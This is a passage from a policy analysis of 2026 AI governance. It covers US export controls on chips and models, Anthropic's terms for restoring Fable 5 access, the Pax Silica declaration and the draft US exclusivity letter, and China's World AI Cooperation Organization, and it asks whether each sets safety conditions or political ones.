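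These final terms come closer to a pure safety condition than anything else in the episode. They bound Anthropic, and once it accepted them, customers in Jakarta and London got Fable 5 back at the same time. A foreign government would still be bothered that Washington receives the reports of misuse, including misuse by that government's own citizens. It would also be bothered that Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed, a condition that could cover almost anything. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. A few weeks later, Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should not be one country's "solo performance".

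The idea of trusted partners survived inside the United States. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the White House had begun deciding which companies could use new models first. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. One of the people said a new cybersecurity clearinghouse, "Gold Eagle", would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official denied this and said companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

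If the anonymous accounts are right, the two-way test can't be applied here, because nobody has published a condition to test. That secrecy may be worse for a club than an openly political rule. Governments can decide whether to meet an explicit demand to break with China, but they don't know what to change when decisions are made privately, case by case.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected on other grounds. He responded to a new Chinese model that had nearly caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 by warning that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

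### Chips for war support and for money

In the same month, the United States relaxed its limits on AI chips for the United Arab Emirates "Following Support in Iran Conflict", according to a headline that ran alongside MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If that support earned the chips, the condition was plainly political, and a country can't meet it by hiring guards or testing models. The Emirates may also have accepted strict security terms, in which case it matters whether a neutral state offering the same terms would have got the same chips. But other Gulf and Asian governments will have noticed the order of events, and they may reasonably conclude that they would get chips faster by helping in a war than by passing an audit.

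Rivals sometimes get access too. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the change to Trump's announcement that approved Chinese customers could buy such chips if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

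A payment to Washington of a quarter of a chip's price is neither a safety condition nor a political one. It complicates the claim that American controls simply follow alliances, since China could now apply to buy a chip that BIS would previously have refused it. It also weakens the security argument, because a buyer's willingness to pay is no evidence of how it will use the chips.

### The November 2026 rule

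Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent them by paying a data centre in a country such as Malaysia for computing time. In mid-November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule to stop this, effective November 19. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that an expert on export controls had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

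The first part applies everywhere. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is only about 760 H100s. It covers a single site or several linked ones, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's computing across buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. They must also investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

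An ally gets no special treatment under this part. A Norwegian data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company needs a licence just as a Malaysian one does. The requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it would still apply if a Chinese developer tested its models more thoroughly than any American one. This makes it a political condition about dealings with a rival. The draft American letter on dual membership in Pax Silica would apply a similar condition to governments. The one exception based on use lets online shops and social media companies keep renting chips to run their recommendation systems, which presumably worry Washington less than the training of frontier models.

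The second part now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because Lutnick judged that these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Exporters therefore need a licence to supply a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor, but not an identical American-owned one nearby.

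The concern about diversion has some basis. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips, and BIS noted in 2025 that Chinese companies were buying through foreign subsidiaries. A record of leakage reflects how a country handles chips, so a rule that responds to it can be a safety condition even if every country on the list is non-aligned. But a country must be able to get off the list by stopping the leaks.

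The rule gives governments some reason to try. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them, add licence requirements or blacklist companies. Any state could avoid these penalties by policing its own data centres. But Brazil had signed WAICO's founding agreement four months earlier, and a Brazilian official might reasonably wonder whether smuggling was the only reason for the listing. The whole rule raises similar doubts because it came out shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi. If Washington traded it away at a summit, that would suggest it had been a bargaining chip as well as a security measure.

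### When trust is a safety matter

Defenders of these controls can reply that the two-way test draws too sharp a distinction. Theft, espionage and military use are dangers in their own right, and some of them depend on who the user is. Guards and windowless rooms can protect a model from burglars, but not from a government that can order the guards to open the door. If a seller fears that a country's army will use a model to plan cyberattacks, security standards for the country's data centres won't address that danger, and the seller has to consider what the government is likely to do.

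This argument is strongest for model weights and large clusters of chips in countries whose armed forces are the main worry. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so a club that waited for proof of misuse before refusing access would act too late. Even a club that cared only about safety might refuse China the weights of its most dangerous models, whatever laws China had.

Trust also affects whether anyone can check compliance. In the test, a distant state has met the safety condition, but in practice someone has to verify that. A friendly country's twice-yearly chip reports are easier to believe when its officials share intelligence with Washington and its courts will punish false statements. The same reasoning helps explain why the November rule exempts American companies, since US prosecutors can reach the parent firm.

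But if verification is the problem, a club can make it a condition of membership. It could require chip counts, outside auditors and unannounced inspections. Some states, probably including China, would refuse, and the club could then exclude them for a reason unrelated to their alliances. If the club turned away a state that accepted all of this, it could no longer cite lack of trust as a safety argument. The Diffusion Rule let accredited outside firms certify data centres in middle-tier countries, which shows that such verification is feasible at least on paper. However, the rule still kept those data centres a generation behind.

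BIS also argued that delaying the spread of the newest models and largest clusters would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it applies to Norway as much as to Vietnam, and the 18 top-tier countries, including Norway, faced no delay. BIS also wrote that some risk of theft or diversion exists even in an allied country with strong export controls. The gap between the tiers is easier to explain by the rule's other stated aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI.

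The security case for restricting access is weakest when customers use a model over the internet, because the developer can see what they do and close their accounts. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards did make internet access dangerous for a time, but an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. A safety condition would have applied to everyone until Anthropic fixed the fault. That is roughly what happened, though only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart.

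A government that supports the United States in war, as the Emirates did, shows which side it is on. It may also be more willing to admit American inspectors, but its support doesn't show that its data centres are secure against leaks.

Malaysia may soon provide a better test than any of these. On November 12, days before the new rule came out, its government announced that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. If Malaysia passes and enforces the law while still trading freely with China, its removal from the list would show that the listing was a safety condition. If it stays on the list, its neighbours will have little reason to copy the law.

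## Pax Silica and the US demand for exclusive membership

Governments choose to join Pax Silica, whereas the November chip rule applies to Malaysia with or without its government's consent. Pax Silica is therefore the closest thing the United States has to an AI club with a list of members. American officials have drafted a letter telling those members that they can't also belong to China's organisation. This makes Pax Silica the best available example of an exclusivity rule being developed, although its members have promised almost nothing about safety.

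### What the signatories promised

The founding countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration on December 12, 2025, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Its architect was Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. It aims to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to reduce dependence on China, which the declaration does not name.

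*Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025) includes the full declaration. The signatories state shared views, using verbs such as "affirm", "recognize" and "believe", but set no deadlines, sums of money or penalties. The most specific passages concern trade and security. The signatories intend to act against dumping and other "non-market" practices, tighten their screening of investments, and build trusted cables and data centres. They also see a need to cooperate in enforcing their existing laws that protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control".

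The Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, in its paper *Pax Silica*, describes the declaration as non-binding and mainly a signal to the rest of the world, since it introduces no new semiconductor policy. The declaration also has no admission criteria or procedure for expelling a member, and it does not mention membership in other groups.

### What members get

In return, the signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full technology stack. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, because in March the offer came with no licensing requirements. But membership hasn't exempted members from ordinary export controls. Singapore, a founding member, is still one of the five countries for which exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips since November 19.

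Members can share in investment opportunities, though it is unclear how much public money supports them. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip infrastructure, and that it hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from the records how much of this aid Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

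The department also offered up to $50 million for a cargo-checking system, the "Silicon Highway", starting in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to flag risky ones, and speed qualifying cargo through customs. In the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), officials told applicants that the second phase could benefit "potential partners" as well as signatories, so a country might get the system without joining. If faster customs clearance were limited to members, it could lead companies to choose suppliers inside the group, as the North American rules on car parts did.

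The Commerce Department separately runs an American AI export programme, which promotes complete packages of hardware, models and applications. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that Pax Silica members will get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. But non-American companies appear to be ineligible to join the consortia that offer the packages. This suits countries that want to buy a working AI system more than it suits Japan or South Korea, whose companies want to sell parts of one.

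At a summit in New Delhi in February, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promoted American AI as a way for other countries to gain "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Four months later, Washington made Anthropic cut off foreign users, which gave buyers reason to doubt this claim.

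### Who has joined

Reports of the membership differ, partly because so many governments signed at a summit in Washington in late June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new parties on June 25. A day later, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten for the week. Both counts could be right if one government signed on another day.

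Ten appears to be correct, based on official figures. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) names 14 other members besides the United States, which makes 15. Adding ten gives 25, the August total in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the think tank ITIF. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 of the 25.

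| When they joined | Signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| Early 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| By the June 2026 summit | Finland, Greece, India, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | 15 |
| June to August 2026 | Argentina, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, and four others | 25 |

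Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, attended the launch only as a guest and is not among the 21.

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on June 25. The Commission expected better coordination among allies and new business for European companies. It also presented the signature as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". The signature came shortly after a package of laws meant to strengthen Europe's chip supply. Joining did not require the EU to loosen its AI Act, or countries without a comparable law to write one.

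### Reading the texts for safety

The declaration imposes no duty to test models, manage their risks or report accidents. The closest it comes to addressing safety is a statement that "trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity. It mentions frontier models once, in a list of products on which the signatories would like to work together. Pax Silica is therefore a supply-chain club with a loosely political condition that members be trusted partners, and Washington has the largest say in who can be trusted.

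At the June summit, 35 countries and regions signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually known as the AI Opportunity Statement. It is open to governments both inside and outside Pax Silica. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, and private investment in data centres and in both open and closed models. They also want to explore exporting their AI technology together. The word "test" appears only once, in a passage about what start-ups and other builders should be free to do.

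This statement is not enforceable, so a government could sign it and still require developers to submit frontier models for inspection. But a minister who proposed such a law would have to explain how it fitted with a promise to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". In the small model from earlier, the safety cost *c* of joining is about zero, and it may be negative for a government that wants a reason not to regulate.

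This could change. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the Trump administration rejects any AI framework from international governing bodies, but that a senior State Department official saw possible benefits in working with partners on some issues. If Pax Silica's members agreed on common tests for, say, models that can find and exploit software flaws, the group would start to resemble an AI safety club.

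Until then, neither Pax Silica's growth from 7 members to 25 nor a refusal to join is good evidence of how countries would respond to safety rules. Pax Silica can show how governments react to a political condition, particularly an exclusivity rule, but this is relevant to safety clubs only if their founders add such a rule to the safety requirements.

### The draft letter

On August 14, 2026, Reuters described an undated State Department draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, in a report that the South African site TechCentral republished. The draft read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that a country could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An anonymous American official confirmed that countries "can't have it both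 ways".

The draft did not name China, but its target was plainly WAICO. Kazakhstan had alarmed Washington by joining both groups. It was the only country then known to have done so.

The passages that Reuters quoted name no organisation, so American officials could decide case by case which groups are "duplicative" and whose expectations conflict. Some of the 35 addressees had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement and had no Pax Silica membership to lose, so for them the letter would be a warning about joining later.

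The passages also concern memberships, not purchases, so a country could leave WAICO and keep running Chinese open-weight models. It would give up only what China reserves for WAICO's members, which is much milder than the exclusivity rule in the small model. A mild rule would drive fewer countries away but also do less to separate them from Chinese technology.

### Whether Washington sent it

Washington had not sent the letter when Reuters published its report, and Reuters could not determine when officials would send it or whether they would change the text first. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

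Only a later commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, reports that a letter arrived. According to its AI-generated summary, the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that membership did not oblige it to choose between the United States and China, but in August Singapore received a letter telling it to choose. Elsewhere, the summary states only that Washington has "reportedly" warned the signatories. The writer may have mistaken the leaked draft for a delivered letter. Neither Washington nor Singapore appears to have confirmed the delivery, so it remains unproven that the exclusivity rule became official policy.

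Washington's next public step was to deepen cooperation within a smaller group. On November 15, Helberg gathered the seven original members plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates at a "Founders Retreat", where all ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did the EU, Germany or the Netherlands, so its absence does not indicate punishment. Singapore signed, regardless of what, if anything, it had received in August.

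According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten signatories agreed that they want to protect technologies whose theft or transfer could give a hostile power a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and data networks. They proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. The reported terms include no ban on joining a rival organisation, though the signatories call themselves "aligned partners".

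This text comes closer to a safety condition than the original declaration did, because it deals with protection against theft. But it does not protect outsiders from accidents with the technology. The lack of any reported duty to test the technology is rather striking, given that the State Department now calls it "Super Intelligence".

### Would exclusivity make members more reliable?

Washington's argument is mostly about credibility. The anonymous official found it hard to see how a country could present itself as a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with "a competing vision for AI". The argument has some force because the declaration does not oblige its signatories to do anything. Giving up WAICO would be a sacrifice, so the other members would learn more from that than from a second signature. Coordinated export controls also depend on each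 member enforcing them when a Chinese customer offers a high price, and a member hoping for favours from Beijing might enforce them less strictly.

Another worry is that a country in both groups could pass technology or confidential plans from one to the other. At present this is a weak reason for the rule, because Pax Silica gives its members very little to leak. Chips leak through companies and data centres, which BIS regulates directly, and Singapore's government renouncing WAICO would not affect a smuggler there. The worry will become more serious if the new working groups start to share details of weak points in ports and chip factories.

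The United States also hopes to deprive China of resources, and China has used its near-monopolies in critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war. Washington would prefer that Kazakhstan's large mineral reserves supply its own side. But the draft's exclusivity rule would not stop Kazakh companies from selling ore to China, and expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would leave the members with less influence over where the ore goes.

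### What critics say

Christopher Cytera, a technology executive writing for the think tank CEPA, argued that the criteria for joining were unclear and the commitments vague. The early members did not include Taiwan, Germany or the Netherlands, where much of the essential manufacturing takes place. Cytera inferred that Washington cared more about a country's foreign policy than about what it made. Germany and the Netherlands have since joined, which partly answers his complaint, and Kazakhstan's admission suggests that minerals can make up for imperfect alignment with Washington. But there are still no public requirements for joining or remaining a member.

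The United States has decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a fee while pressing partners to coordinate their controls. Cytera also quotes Pablo Chavez of CNAS, who describes this as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The decision especially weakens the credibility argument, because members could reasonably ask why a seat in WAICO makes them unreliable when the United States earns money from sales of advanced chips to China.

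If Caixin Global is right about the assurance to Singapore in May, the draft letter also amounted to a change of terms. Even without that assurance, the governments that signed the declaration agreed to a text with no exclusivity rule. Current members might comply with a rule added afterwards, but prospective members would learn that the conditions can become stricter after they join. If the founders of a future safety club said that its entry conditions were only about testing, prospective members would likewise suspect that others could be added later.

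The China analyst Rui Ma thinks the letter may do more harm than good. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* reports Ma's argument that the world sees the US using supply chains as a weapon while China promotes open technology, and that alliances don't last forever. Chinese state media have used this contrast. After the San Francisco meeting, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. But China's openness may have limits, since Reuters reported that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of the country's best models.

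There is little evidence yet that the letter has driven countries towards China. WAICO had grown from 29 signatories to 38 by August 19, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the draft letter had become public only five days earlier, and governments rarely decide to join an international organisation that fast.

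## China's Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO, which American officials evidently had in mind when they drafted their letter, has no safety condition for entry. Kazakhstan's double membership suggests that it has no exclusivity rule either. A government can join without changing its laws, so WAICO is hardly a club in the sense that matters for Pax Silica or the chip controls. It grew out of two earlier documents in which China objected to clubs in general.

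### From the 2023 Initiative to the Action Plan

Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. In the initiative, China said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral pressure to disrupt supply chains. By that standard, an AI safety club would be objectionable even if it sold chips to every country that passed its tests, because it would still refuse to sell to the others.

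In the Initiative, China also called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping them under human control. It wanted companies that sell AI abroad to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It supported discussions within the United Nations framework on an international institution to govern AI.

Premier Li Qiang announced the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and the proposal for WAICO in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* lists the plan's stated principles as benefit to people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

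The plan's tenth point covers safety. Under it, governments would assess risks promptly, manage AI systems by category and level of risk, test them, and share information about threats. They would also spend more on making models interpretable and look for ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. A safety club's testing law would contain much of this. But the plan has no computing threshold, licence, inspector or penalty, so a government could endorse all of it without examining a model.

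Sovereignty mainly limits what countries may demand of one another. The eleventh point makes the UN the main channel for AI governance and calls for respect for national sovereignty and differences in development. A country could still choose to adopt a testing law, but the principle would complicate inspections of its laboratories by any outside body, including WAICO.

On open source, the plan favours cross-border developer communities, shared technical documentation, and compatible products. This would let poorer countries build cheaply on others' work. However, the plan promises the free flow only of "non-sensitive" technical resources, so Beijing could classify its best models as sensitive.

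The plan relies on three existing bodies for technical standards: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. American and European engineers work on the committees of all three, so standards written there would tend to keep American and Chinese technology compatible.

The plan's capacity-building measures include infrastructure, joint laboratories, training courses, and platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. Mutual recognition could either harden or weaken the division between blocs. If Indonesia accepted a Chinese assessment of a Chinese model, the model could go on sale there without a second test, while an American model might still need one. If Chinese and Western testing bodies accepted each other's results, a country could use both Chinese and Western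 models at less cost.

### What the founding agreement sets up

Twenty-nine governments signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its independence departs somewhat from the 2023 Initiative, in which China backed talks on an institution within the UN framework. UN members that don't sign the agreement have no vote in WAICO.

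SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that any state can join WAICO. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so an American ally could follow the work without joining.

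"Any state" has at least one likely exception. Beijing does not regard Taiwan as a state, so the island almost certainly can't join.

The agreement's aims for the organisation include mitigating AI's risks and promoting safe, secure and trustworthy systems. But neither account lists any duty on members to test models, report accidents or admit inspectors. WAICO looks much like Pax Silica in this respect.

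The two accounts also do not give the voting rule, the scale of financial contributions, or the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to enter into force. The voting rule could determine who controls the organisation's decisions. The other members could outvote China if each member had one vote, but China would probably dominate if votes were weighted by contributions. If the Council worked by consensus, a single government could block a safety standard that all the others wanted.

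China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 in a one-sentence decision, which the Beijing Daily published (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first founding member to approve it and that preparations for full operation were continuing. On November 18, Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, which left the Foreign Ministry to notify Beijing, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Most of the countries listed as members have so far only signed the agreement.

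### Who signed

| Region | July 16, 2026 | July 30–31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, Congo (Brazzaville) | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| The Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
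| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
| Total | 29 | 37 |

The ceremony took place on the eve of a conference that drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many of the governments represented in Shanghai therefore did not sign. Among the eight later signatories, ministers represented Brunei and Togo, according to Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Diplomats posted to China represented the other six.

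WAICO had reached 38 countries by August 19, and EconoTimes still gave that total in November, without naming the 38th. Growth therefore seems to have stopped soon after the American draft letter leaked. American pressure may have contributed, but the keenest governments had probably joined at the ceremony or within a few weeks of it, so a pause would be normal even without that pressure. The total gives no sign that the letter prompted a rush towards China or scared signatories into leaving.

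SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries hold nearly half of the world's population. National population figures put the share closer to 40 percent, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of the group's total. Population is also a poor measure of influence in AI. China is the only signatory with developers near the frontier, and SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities.

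### What China has promised

China's most specific pledge at the July conference was 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026). Split equally among the 36 signatories other than China, that would be about 140 places each. This would be enough to staff a testing agency in a small country, if the courses taught testing, but not to train a national workforce.

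According to SESEC, WAICO's own programme has three priorities. One is capacity building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. Another is matching supply with demand, which in practice would often mean introducing a ministry that wants an AI system to a company that sells one. The third is supporting the UN, including its Global Digital Compact. The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, gives a more technical list of functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The list includes harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

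WAICO membership so far seems to add little to *b*, the value of a China-led group's technology in the small model. China offered the training places to developing countries, with no reported requirement that they sign. For now, then, a country would lose little by leaving WAICO.

This could change if the matching service came with cheap loans, or if China reserved computing power for members. Then WAICO would have something to withhold, and Beijing would face the same temptation as Washington to attach conditions.

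### How WAICO compares with fourteen other instruments

In June 2026, a month before the signing, William Guey and colleagues at universities in Beijing and Rio de Janeiro tried to place WAICO among existing arrangements. They coded fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions, ranging from the EU's AI Act to a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies. Guey and colleagues scored the emphasis that each placed on certain principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them into an index:

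orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3, for one concerned only with the other three principles. They also scored how open each instrument was to states, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership.

| Instrument | Orientation | Openness to members |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
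| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues found that Western-led bodies were narrower and more concerned with rights and safety. Texts from developing countries put more emphasis on sovereignty and development, but most were regional. The study concluded that only WAICO and China's 2023 Initiative combined universal membership with a strong orientation towards sovereignty and development, and saw this as the beginning of a second pole in AI governance.

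WAICO fills a real gap, but a narrower one than this suggests. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all and also scores above zero. It falls outside the supposedly empty corner only if that corner begins between +1.0 and +1.5. The smallest step in the coding is half a point, so a different judgment about one principle could give UNESCO the same score as the 2023 Initiative. Guey and colleagues have a better argument when they point out that UNESCO's text is anchored in human rights, because that is a substantive difference wherever the corner begins.

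The index also subtracts safety from development, as though a body had to choose between them. An instrument with full marks on all five principles would score +1, no higher than UNESCO. WAICO could score +2 with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety and none for rights, so its +2 doesn't show that it neglects safety. The separate safety score would be more useful than the index for the argument about safety clubs.

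Guey and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They coded WAICO from statements of intent but compared it with negotiated laws, which tend to be more specific. Nobody has tested whether other coders would give the same scores. The fifteen cases were drawn from more than a hundred bodies. WAICO scored 1, tied for last, on a separate five-point scale that measures whether a body has a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. The July agreement would raise that score.

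### Three predictions and the real roster

The study ended with three expectations that anyone could check once the membership was known.

The first prediction, that members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, was right. None of the 37 belongs to the G7, the EU or the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies. Brunei and Oman are rich, and Russia fits the description poorly, but they are exceptions. The prediction was also fairly safe, since reports about which regions the invitees came from were already circulating. Some members have taken part in Western-led work on AI safety, though. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya endorsed the declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

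Most developing countries, including India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico, have not joined either, so WAICO can't yet speak for the developing world.

The second expectation, that the founding arrangements would impose no values-based or political condition, also holds on paper, apart from the problem of Taiwan. The roster includes electoral democracies such as Brazil alongside Myanmar and Cuba, which makes a test of regime type unlikely. Still, open admission at the founding is weak evidence of how China will treat members later. China could favour friendly governments when it allocates training places or contracts, and the admission terms would not show this.

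The third prediction, that WAICO would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, was correct. A group of mostly advanced economies founded the partnership in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. Brazil joined that year, and Senegal and Serbia joined in 2022. Serbia hosted the partnership's ministerial meeting in December 2024. All three signed WAICO's agreement on the first day, and they are the only countries on both lists, 3 out of 37.

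When the Global Partnership on AI merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024, 38 of its 44 member countries were OECD members. Of the other six, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have now joined WAICO, while Argentina, India and Singapore have joined Pax Silica.

Six countries that once sat together in a Western-led forum have joined different new ones, and none has joined both. This is roughly what an early stage of sorting would look like, though six countries are too few to support a firm conclusion. However, joining either group did not require leaving that forum, and neither group requires much of its members. The countries could be choosing according to what they want, since Brazil may care more about widening access to AI and Singapore more about securing chips.

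Guey and colleagues wrote that a small overlap in membership would reflect the free choice of states, because WAICO is open to all. But by their own coding, the partnership screens members for shared values, so Belarus and Iran could hardly have joined both groups even if they had wanted to. For countries that could have joined both, choice may explain much of their membership.

### Rule-maker, caucus or complement to the UN

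The case for seeing WAICO as a rival rule-maker is based mostly on its technical functions. If WAICO trains officials on Chinese systems, introduces ministries to Chinese suppliers and then harmonises standards among the resulting customers, Chinese practice could become the common rule without the Council passing binding rules. SESEC raises this possibility, asking whether the open structure will produce real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. However, the Action Plan sends standards work to the ITU and the other established bodies, where China has to persuade Western engineers too. A separate WAICO standard that conflicted with those bodies' standards would be much better evidence of a rival rulebook than the word "harmonising".

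Guey and colleagues think WAICO looks most like a caucus, where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to larger forums. Its membership and emphasis on capacity building fit this description well. But developing countries already have such a caucus at the UN, the Group of 77, which has more than 130 members and works closely with China. WAICO adds a headquarters, a secretariat and a specialised subject. It also gives more prominence to China, whose companies want to sell to the other members. Those members may all agree with Beijing on export controls, but Brazil and China would have quite different interests on whether a foreign supplier should let a buyer's inspectors examine its model.

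China presents WAICO as a complement to the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes a speech in which he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and warned that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy but did not make it part of the UN. WAICO and the UN could easily compete for the attention of small foreign ministries that have one or two people working on AI.

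The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a precedent for a Chinese-led organisation that began as a suspected rival and became something closer to a complement. Xi proposed it in 2013 to lend for roads, power lines and similar projects. The Obama administration urged its allies to stay out, partly because it was concerned about lending standards. Britain applied to join anyway in March 2015, and an American official complained to the press about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy followed within days, and Australia and South Korea soon after. The bank had 57 founding members, but the United States and Japan never joined.

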